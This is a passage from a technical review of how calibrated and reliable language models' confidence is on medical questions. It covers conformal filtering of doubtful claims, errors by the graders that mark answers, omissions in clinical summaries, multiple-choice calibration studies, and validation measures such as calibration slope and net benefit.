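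High confidence in each claim does not imply high confidence in the letter. If a letter contains 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A single percentage for the letter could refer to any of several events:

| What the number could mean | Value for 20 independent claims at 95% |
|---|---|
| A claim picked at random is true | 95% |
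| Every claim is true | 36% |
| At least 18 of the 20 claims are true | 92% |
| At most three claims are false | 98% |

A model that reports 95% for this letter and one that reports 36% could both be perfectly calibrated. A doctor may want to know something different, for example whether the main recommendation is right, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong admission date. The figures also depend on how the text is divided, and *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) notes that there is no agreed way to divide it.

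Claims in a real letter are rarely independent. A model writes each word based on the words before it, so a wrong diagnosis near the top is likely to lead to the wrong drug and the wrong follow-up. Suppose that ten of the 20 claims, including the diagnosis, are either all true or all false, and the other ten are independent. The chance that everything is true is then 0.95<sup>11</sup>, or 57%. If all 20 were either true together or false together, it would be 95%. If no letter contained more than one error, the chance would be zero, because the average is one false claim per letter in all these cases and so every letter would contain exactly one. Even with perfectly calibrated confidence in each claim, the chance that the whole letter is true could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%, and measuring it requires marked letters.

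### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes the least certain claims until what remains meets a chosen standard, for example that 80% of answers contain no false claim. It does not require a model of how claims depend on one another. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past cases to set an error limit for new ones.

The procedure starts with *n* calibration answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, a scoring method rates each claim, and people mark the claims true or false. For every answer, the researcher finds the lowest cut-off at which all the surviving claims are true. If an answer has a true claim scored 0.9, a false one scored 0.7 and a true one scored 0.6, the cut-off must be just above 0.7, and the true claim at 0.6 is lost too. The researcher then sorts the *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest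 and, for a permitted error rate α, chooses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system applies this cut-off to every new answer, deletes the claims that score below it, and joins the rest into readable text. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.2, *k* is 41. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that nothing systematically distinguishes it from them, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the calibration cut-offs. The chosen cut-off is high enough in 41 of those positions, a probability of 41/51, or 80.4%.

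The guarantee holds even if the scores are not calibrated. It would hold even with random scores, but the method would then delete almost everything. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best practical results by sampling five more answers and counting how many contained each claim, which is sample agreement applied to claims.

They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets and marked the answers themselves. About a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but deleted roughly half of the claims. For real questions typed into Google, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims, and a similar gain in mathematics required deleting about a tenth. One filtered biography of a Canadian journalist kept his newspaper, books and teaching, but lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations.

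Deleting a claim can also leave the remaining claims without support. Mohri and Hashimoto's method evaluates each claim separately, so it could delete "the patient has kidney failure" but keep "the dose should therefore be halved." *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over questions, so a system could meet an 80% target by being right 95% of the time on common diseases and 50% of the time on rare ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that the reliability of filtered biographies varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method can extend the guarantee to groups chosen in advance, such as medical topics.

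Two changes kept more of the text. On questions from patients and the public, answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a target of 90% probability that the filtered answer had no unsupported claims left only 24% of the claims. Learning a better combination of four confidence scores raised this to 39%. Letting the target vary then allowed most answers to keep at least 70% of their claims, with a lower stated probability. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims. In effect, this gives the reader a calibrated confidence for a paragraph, though many patients would not be very reassured by a 63% chance that medical advice contains no error.

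The usual guarantee also averages over all possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of that guarantee and recommends one that applies to the calibration set in hand. With a small set, a hospital's actual rate can differ noticeably from the average. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into calibration and test halves, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, partly because the test halves were small too.

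Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new cases differ from the calibration set. They had open models answer from reference texts, then used a calibrated cut-off to filter the claims in each answer. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and applied the cut-off to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

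An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claim. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text still answers the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

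In medical summaries, flagging a doubtful sentence may be safer than deleting it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that flags such sentences, with a limit of 15% on the share of summaries that contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. On five sets of medical documents, the actual share was between 5.7% and 12.8%. The system flagged 8% to 24% of all sentences, including 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Bedi and colleagues calibrated and tested it on documents from the same collections, so the result confirms that the method works when new documents resemble the calibration documents, as it assumes. They say that a new setting needs fresh calibration with local examples.

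### When the marker makes mistakes

Every result so far depends on marking text as true or false. Researchers rarely have people mark thousands of free-text answers. Instead, they often use a judge model or a program that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines how marking errors change the apparent quality of a confidence score.

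If the errors are random, they make every score look worse without favouring any of them. Suppose a share *a* of the answers marked right are really wrong, and a share *b* of those marked wrong are really right. If these errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, a true AUROC of *A* will appear as

$$A' = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

When *a* and *b* are both 10%, an AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and one of 0.70 as 0.66, so the better score still has the higher measured AUROC.

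Random errors do more harm to a calibration test. Take a perfectly calibrated model that is right for 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence, and a marker that misjudges one answer in ten. The measured accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

so the model appears overconfident by eight points. At 50% confidence, the same marker would create no gap at all. Some of the overconfidence that studies report on hard questions may therefore come from faulty marks, as the disputed answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* suggest.

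Rankings become misleading when the grading method and the confidence score share a bias, and answer length is the clearest example. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, penalises answers that are longer than the reference. If the reference is "protamine", the one-word reply "protamine" scores 1, while "Protamine sulfate is the drug that reverses heparin" shares one word out of eight and scores 0.22. Kuhn and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3, which would count the longer answer as wrong, though they reached similar conclusions with other rules, including exact matching. When the confidence score is the product of token probabilities, it also falls with length. A long correct answer can therefore get low confidence and be marked wrong, which makes the low confidence look justified.

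Santilli and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty under seven methods of marking answers, using four models and four sets of questions. Changing only the marking method changed which estimate performed best. Answer length alone competed well with real uncertainty measures under several word-overlap methods, but it came last when judge models marked the answers. Judge models also agreed best with people on 450 answers, each marked by four annotators. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using judge models, after checking them against human marks for each new task.

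Judge models may be biased. If the same model states its confidence and marks the answers, it may repeat the same mistake in both roles. Santilli and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that vocabulary or writing style could influence both the judge's marks and the stated confidence. This is plausible because Kim and Kang found that models are more confident in a correct answer when it is in its standard form, and a judge may also prefer familiar phrasing.

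These errors carry over to conformal guarantees. In Cherian and colleagues' medical test, a claim counted as true if GPT-3.5-Turbo found support for it in a reference answer, and another language model had written many of those answers. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label their calibration data and state that their guarantees hold relative to those labels. On 46 documents that clinicians also marked, Bedi and colleagues' system flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered unsupported.

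### Information that is missing

If a summary omits a penicillin allergy, it contains no claim about the allergy that could be given a confidence score. Repeated sampling may not reveal the omission, because every sample could leave out the same fact. Deleting uncertain claims can also create omissions, which the guarantee on the remaining text does not cover.

Omissions may be more common than unsupported statements in clinical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five unsupported statements in 147 AI-written summaries. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, in which 47% of the summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

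To find an omission, a checker has to start from the patient's record, decide which facts matter and look for them in the summary, so the score applies to a sentence in the record. OmitEHR learns what matters from 5,000 hospital admissions by predicting which sentences in the notes the clinician's summary covered. For a new summary, it ranks the sentences in the notes, and a judge model checks whether the summary includes the content of the top 100. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suggested omissions for each of 25 admissions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on a judge model to decide what mattered. Because OmitEHR learns from past summaries, it will probably learn to ignore whatever clinicians have habitually left out.

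Conformal methods can also limit omissions. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) sets a cut-off on sentence importance so that a summary keeps a chosen share of the important sentences. Bedi and colleagues use two cut-offs and flag a sentence in the record if it seems both important and absent from the summary. They have to calibrate the two together, because adding the second cut-off after calibrating the first would remove some flags and could break the guarantee.

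Their system kept the average share of missed omissions between 2% and 10%, but to do so it flagged about a quarter of the sentences in short radiology reports and 62% to 72% of those in three sets of longer documents. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged 236 sentences per patient, so checking them would be close to rereading the record. If a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain, there may be no record to compare the answer with, so someone must first decide what a complete answer should contain.

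### What "likely" means in generated text

Clinicians often express uncertainty in words. An example summary in *OmitEHR* lists a flare of a chronic lung disease, pneumonia and a viral illness as possible causes of a patient's symptoms, "with the first most likely". Language models write such hedges too. Each hedge expresses a degree of confidence in one claim in the text, and a researcher can compare it either with how often claims hedged that way are true or with the model's internal uncertainty.

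The two comparisons can give different results. In the example of ten diagnoses, "probably a pulmonary embolism" is a fair description of a model that gives this diagnosis six times out of ten, and "clearly a pulmonary embolism" would overstate its certainty. If the model diagnoses pneumonia all ten times, "clearly pneumonia" matches its internal state but is wrong when the patient has an embolism.

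Either comparison needs a number for each phrase, such as those Tian and colleagues took from their survey. Even when researchers explicitly ask for confidence phrases, the phrases seem only loosely linked to the model's internal uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that making an answer look like the model's own raised the confidence expressed in phrases more than it raised P(True), so something other than the answer's content affected the phrases more than the probability. The link could be looser still for a "likely" that a model writes unprompted in the middle of a paragraph, because the word may just follow the conventions of medical prose.

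Hedges also complicate the methods for free text. "The patient may have pneumonia" is hard to mark wrong even if the patient does not have it. In Mohri and Hashimoto's framework, a less specific statement is more likely to count as correct because more possible facts support it, so a model could meet a factuality target by being vague. A program that splits text into claims can drop the "may" and turn a reasonable possibility into a false assertion. Hedges can also distort semantic entropy. "Probably an embolism" does not imply "an embolism", so a strict rule would put the two replies in different groups and treat them as different diagnoses.

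A more direct test is to collect the claims that a model calls "likely" and count how many are true. Diagnoses and drug side effects need separate counts, because "likely" claims may be true 60% of the time for one and 90% for the other. The test also has to include claims without a hedge, since readers usually take them as certain.

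## How well do models judge their own answers to medical questions?

On medical examination questions, the best-calibrated models of 2025 stated confidence that differed from their accuracy by about six percentage points on average. The same models did much worse on harder cases with images. Models also often picked an answer when researchers had removed the correct one.

### Six models on the same questions

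Boie and colleagues asked each of six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were more accurate. For comparison, the last column shows the ECE each model would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, which equals its error rate. The study does not include this comparison.

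| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it had always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Sonnet 4.5's expected calibration error (ECE) was about half of what it would have been if the model had given 100% confidence for every answer. Gemini 2.5's ECE was almost the same as it would have been with constant 100% confidence, so its percentages did little to improve calibration, though they may still have tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

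The gap in average ECE between dermatology (0.041) and social and preventive medicine (0.141) may reflect accuracy, which was highest in dermatology and lowest in social and preventive medicine, rather than how well the models judged their own answers. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.01 in a specialty where it is right 94% of the time and 0.11 in one where it is right 84% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% would have an average ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions by chance. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and have clearer official answers, but they did not test either idea.

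### Counting confident mistakes

An ECE of 0.10 does not show how often a model is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues also write that it means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. A model that states 90% confidence on each of ten questions and gets them all right has an ECE of 0.10 but has made no mistakes. A model that states 60% each time and is right half the time has the same ECE, but it was not confident in any of its answers. A model that states 90% each time and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero, yet one in ten of its answers is wrong at 90% confidence.

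If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) cannot exceed its error rate. An ECE of 0.10 then means that at least one answer in ten is wrong, but it doesn't show how confident the model was in those answers.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still make many confident mistakes, so these have to be counted directly. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 500 MedMCQA questions. These mistakes made up 18% of all GPT-4o's answers, although its ECE was only 0.119. They made up 3.4% of GPT-5's answers, and its ECE was 0.040. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident in this test, with a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%.

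### Finding the wrong answers

A doctor who can't check every answer could start with those the model is least confident about. How well this works depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Older models discriminated poorly. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models, all since superseded, on 655 examination questions and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. For each question, the models divided 100% confidence among four options. Their mean confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 5.4 points, while Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong.

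In models of the same period, token probability was much better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen answer letter, which did better in every model.

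For GPT-4o, Bentegeac and colleagues also chose the cut-off for each score that best separated right from wrong answers. From their figures, a doctor who checked every answer below the token probability cut-off would check about 28% of the answers and find 87% of the mistakes. With stated confidence, the doctor would check about 38% and find 74%. Both results are somewhat inflated because the cut-offs were chosen and tested on the same questions.

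Token probability's advantage may not extend far beyond this kind of test. The prompt asked for only a letter and a confidence rating, so the answer was a single token with no written reasoning before it. The study left out Claude and Gemini because their providers did not supply token probabilities at the time. Results also varied with language. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, the two smallest models.

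Token probability also works less well when the model has to write out a diagnosis. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The model was very unsure about the first token, "Ant", but after that the rest of the term followed almost automatically. The average token probability was therefore 0.754, despite the model's doubt when it chose the diagnosis.

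### Asking twenty times

Sample agreement avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. Testoni and Calixto (2026) report in *Mind the Gap* that sample agreement beat both token probability and stated confidence in an earlier comparison on diagnosis and treatment questions, but they note that the models tested are now outdated.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching website. Each model answered every case 20 times and gave a confidence percentage each time. Han and colleagues also combined agreement and stated confidence into a single score. If option *k* appears in *n<sub>k</sub>* of *n* replies, with mean confidence *c<sub>k</sub>*, the score is

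$$W = \max_k \left(\frac{n_k}{n} \times c_k\right)$$

A model might choose option A in 12 of 20 replies, with a mean confidence of 80%, and option B in the other eight, with a mean confidence of 90%. A then scores 48% and B scores 36%, so the model's answer is A, with 48% confidence.

| Model | AUROC: first stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: combined | ECE: first stated confidence | ECE: agreement | ECE: combined |
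|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

The combined score ranked answers best in three of the four models, but the evidence is weak. With 94 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5's AUROC of 0.767 runs from 0.668 to 0.866, which includes the results for both other methods. Han and colleagues also tested the score on the same cases they used to devise it. Some of the gain in calibration comes from multiplying two percentages below 100, which always gives a smaller one. This lowering helps any overconfident model and would harm an underconfident one.

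The ECE columns also show that a model's calibration on one test is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Sonnet 4.5, the best-calibrated model in Boie and colleagues' study, had an ECE of 0.340 here, almost twice GPT-5's. Its first answers were right in only 49% of the cases, compared with 89% of the examination questions, so its higher ECE here is probably another example of the hard-easy effect. The small sample and different prompt may also have contributed.

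Repeated sampling is also slow with models that reason before answering. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Han and colleagues found that about ten answers were enough for stable results, but generating even ten would be too slow in an emergency.

Other tests with medical images had similarly mixed results. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, an August 2026 study of heart tracings, Gemini's mean confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. ChatGPT's Brier score was 0.230, and its mean confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* found that three older models did no better on children's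 wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers blistering diseases of the mouth, reports nearly equal Brier scores for the top diagnoses of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 (0.104 and 0.109), but ECEs of 0.251 and 0.083. Underconfidence could explain why Claude's ECE is so much higher despite the similar Brier score. A model that is right 95% of the time with a stated confidence of always 70% has an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.11, close to Claude's figures. Claude's confidence was also high in only 88 of 200 cases, compared with 128 for Gemini. If underconfidence is the cause, Claude's miscalibration would waste a doctor's time more than it would mislead them.

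### Specialties and kinds of question

To study how results vary within medicine, Testoni and Calixto gave ten open models 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. The models wrote long answers but ended each with one of four lettered options. The researchers could therefore calculate semantic entropy from how ten answers to the same question were spread over the options, without having to decide whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

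Semantic entropy was the best measure of uncertainty overall. No model was best at everything. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, had the best AUROC but some of the worst calibration. It answered only 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its uncertainty scores distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as any other model's. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated.

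Bentegeac and colleagues found the opposite, that more accurate models were better at ranking their correct answers above their incorrect ones. The findings may conflict because the studies used different measures. A weak model makes many mistakes on questions where its answers vary, and semantic entropy detects those easily. A strong model's mistakes may be ones it repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect but token probability sometimes can.

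Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest for most models. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, had the highest accuracy on them (71.5%) but also the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy would get the least reliable uncertainty estimates on those questions. In general, medical training did not improve uncertainty estimates.

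Testoni and Calixto also tested a method that takes less compute, using two models that reason before they answer. They counted the tokens, the questions and the uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a simple formula to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. On the common specialties, the formula's AUROCs were 0.79 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for semantic entropy, but it needed only one answer per question. It was also better calibrated by ECE, although it had the advantage of being trained on marked answers to 40% of the questions.

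Conformal prediction is another way to express uncertainty on multiple-choice questions. It gives a set of options that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. With a target of 90%, DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets contained the right answer 93.8% of the time and had an average of 1.18 options, while Llama-3.1-70B's sets contained it only 85.5% of the time. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), the sets of two open models met their target in both languages. However, they were informative only where the model was accurate, because a set can always include the answer by listing all four options, which doesn't help a doctor choose. In the same study, temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but deferring the questions a model was unsure about helped much only for the most accurate model.

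### When the right answer is not on the list

Ordinary test questions always have an answer, so Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested what models do when there isn't one. They first added warnings to their 500 questions, ranging from "some clinical details may be incomplete" to advice to answer cautiously. Mean confidence barely changed, falling from 80.9% with no warning to 79.8% with the strongest for GPT-5, and from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o.

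The experiment does not show that this is a failure to recognise uncertainty, although they interpret it that way. The warnings were false, since the clinical details and options had not changed. Accuracy also stayed about the same. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time without a warning and 84% with the strongest one. A well-calibrated model's confidence should not change if its chance of being right has not changed.

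The second experiment replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, GPT-5 for 19% and LLaMA-3-8B for 16%. GPT-5's stated confidence, which fell to an average of 69%, was a better warning than its choices. Only 19% of its replies were wrong answers with high confidence, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for LLaMA.

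The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they are. If a question asks which drug reverses heparin, and protamine is not among the options, the question still contains enough information to answer it. "Insufficient information" is therefore also wrong, and a model might reasonably choose the closest alternative.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four newer models with a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct". The models still chose a wrong answer on 6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 18% (Claude Opus 4.8) of 100 questions from the US licensing examination, and on 25% to 41% of 200 MedMCQA questions. These rates are much lower than the 62% to 84% in the earlier experiment, but the models were newer and the prompt told them that the answer might be missing, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due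 to the option's wording.

Models seem to be more cautious when they are given an explicit option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding this option increased caution far more than altering the question did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Patients who type a question into a chatbot do not normally include an option to abstain.

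### Patients who have not told the whole story

A doctor starts a consultation with the patient's complaint and has to find out the rest. To imitate this, Ren and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 increasing amounts of information about a patient, from 1% to 100% in six steps, and asked for a diagnosis at each step. The cases came from artificial patient records, real medical interviews and examination questions without their answer options. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information.

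Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence, and none was consistently the best. With GPT-4.1, the model's stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement between sampled answers on the patient records and interviews, while a measure based on repeated answers did slightly better on the examination questions. They illustrate one weakness of sample agreement with the example of a patient who reports only a fever. The model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common, although the information also fits a cold or pneumonia.

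For GPT-4.1 on the patient records, the correlation between average stated confidence and average accuracy was 0.989 as information accumulated. This correlation is based on only six pairs of averages, one for each amount of information. It could be this high even if confidence were useless for telling which patients the model had misdiagnosed at any one step. The AUROC for the same model and records was 0.682, which is a more realistic guide to how useful stated confidence is for a single patient.

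Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, checks whether there is enough information to support a diagnosis. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model might suggest appendicitis. MedConf then searches medical texts for the signs of appendicitis and ranks them by importance. The model marks each sign as supported or contradicted by what the patient said, or as missing, and uses the list to state its confidence. Here the fever supports the diagnosis, but several decisive signs are missing, so the confidence is only 30%.

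With GPT-4.1, MedConf raised AUROC from 0.682 to 0.795 on the patient records, but only from 0.628 to 0.672 on the interviews. In simulated consultations, a program used the confidence score to decide whether to ask another question or give a diagnosis. MedConf and ordinary stated confidence both led to the right diagnosis 36% of the time, but consultations with MedConf averaged 18 utterances instead of 25. Consultations using token probability ended after about five utterances and reached the right diagnosis 24% of the time. A higher cut-off would have led to more questions, so the comparison depends partly on where Ren and colleagues set the cut-offs.

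To test whether models detect missing information without being prompted to, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions. A good reply would point out the gap, include a question or qualify the advice. The test measures doubt expressed in ordinary words rather than as a percentage.

Four judge models marked the replies. Excluding judges from the same company as the model being judged, the share of overconfident replies was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it rated only 14% as overconfident. Automatically deleting text from the messages produced some poor test cases. Of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab inspected, 14 could still be answered and seven asked for help with writing or administration. In the cases that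 lacked important clinical information, Claude still did best and Gemini worst.

### Questions that defeat routine reasoning

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions that contain all the necessary information but point towards the wrong answer. In one, a patient who takes an anticoagulant has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain, but the question states that the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible. Answering another question, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

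Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models date from 2024 or shortly afterwards, so these scores do not show how well current models perform. The findings on confidence may last longer because they illustrate a general weakness of using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that the models gave the same wrong answers too consistently. On 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% and consistently wrong on 40%, with similar levels of agreement in both groups.

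The questions were designed to trigger a familiar but wrong answer, so models give such answers more often here than they would in practice. The questions are useful for testing whether a model's confidence score is lower when it gives one.

### What examination questions leave out

When a model gives 90% confidence to one of four listed options, that figure can rest on the assumption that one of the four is right. If a doctor asks the same question without a list, the model's confidence also needs to account for diagnoses that nobody has mentioned. Calibration measured on multiple-choice questions does not test this.

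Exam questions also have official answers, whereas clinicians often disagree. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, points out that open clinical answers can be partly right and can vary in specificity. "Pneumonia" may be a good enough answer for admitting a patient but not for choosing an antibiotic. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians marked 50 replies and agreed on 37. One considered 52% of the replies suitably cautious and the other 70%. If a model had stated 70% confidence that each reply was acceptable, its average confidence would have been exactly right by the second clinician's marks but 18 points too high by the first's. Using four models as judges did not resolve the disagreement, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four accepted.

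An examination question also describes a patient at one moment. Ren and colleagues' test adds information in stages while the disease stays the same. A real patient with stomach pain and nausea may reasonably be diagnosed with gastroenteritis in the morning, then develop pain in the lower right abdomen and turn out to have appendicitis. Confidence of 70% in the first diagnosis could be well calibrated for patients with the early symptoms but far too high once the new pain appears. To test this, researchers would have to record the model's confidence at several points in the illness and compare each figure with what happened to patients who looked the same at that stage.

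## What must a clinical classifier show, and does the same hold when a language model gives a label or a risk?

Validating a clinical classifier means showing that its probabilities match what happens to patients, and that people make better decisions with it than without it. Medical statisticians have well-developed ways to measure both. These measurements don't depend on how a model produced its output, so they also apply to a language model that answers "sepsis" or gives a patient a 30% risk of dying in hospital.

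### Five kinds of performance

Van Calster and colleagues sort 32 performance measures into five domains:

| Domain | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Whether patients with the disease get higher probabilities than patients without it | AUROC |
| Calibration | Whether the probabilities match how often patients have the disease | Calibration plot |
| Overall performance | How close the probabilities come to the outcomes | Brier score |
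| Classification | How many patients fall on the right side of a cut-off | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Clinical utility | Whether acting on the model leads to better decisions | Net benefit |

They recommend that every study report AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The last plot would make it easy to see if a model gives nearly everyone the same number, as the models tested by Gao and colleagues did.

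A calibration plot shows the predicted probability on one axis and the share of patients who have the disease on the other. Fitting a smooth curve avoids the arbitrary groups that affect expected calibration error (ECE). For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, nearly the whole curve lay above the diagonal, so its probabilities were too low across the range. A number called the calibration slope shows whether probabilities are too extreme. It is the *b* in

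$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the model's probability and *y* the outcome. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% actually have a risk of 75%, and those with a predicted 10% have 25%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to the ideal of 1.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against measures on which an incorrect model can score better than the correct one, such as accuracy and F1. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are right, and ignores patients correctly labelled as healthy. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score improved but its accuracy and F1 at a 10% cut-off got markedly worse, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have kept the worse probabilities.

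### Net benefit

Good discrimination and calibration do not establish that a model is worth using, because that depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. Net benefit includes this harm through the decision threshold *t*, the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. In general,

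$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and doctors treat at a 10% risk. A model flags 80 of the 100 and also flags 200 healthy patients. Its net benefit is

$$\frac{80}{1000} - \frac{200}{1000} \times \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.058$$

This is worth as much as finding 58 patients with no false alarms. Treating everyone would reach all 100 patients but also 900 people who don't need treatment, for a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Treating nobody also scores 0, so using the model is better than either.

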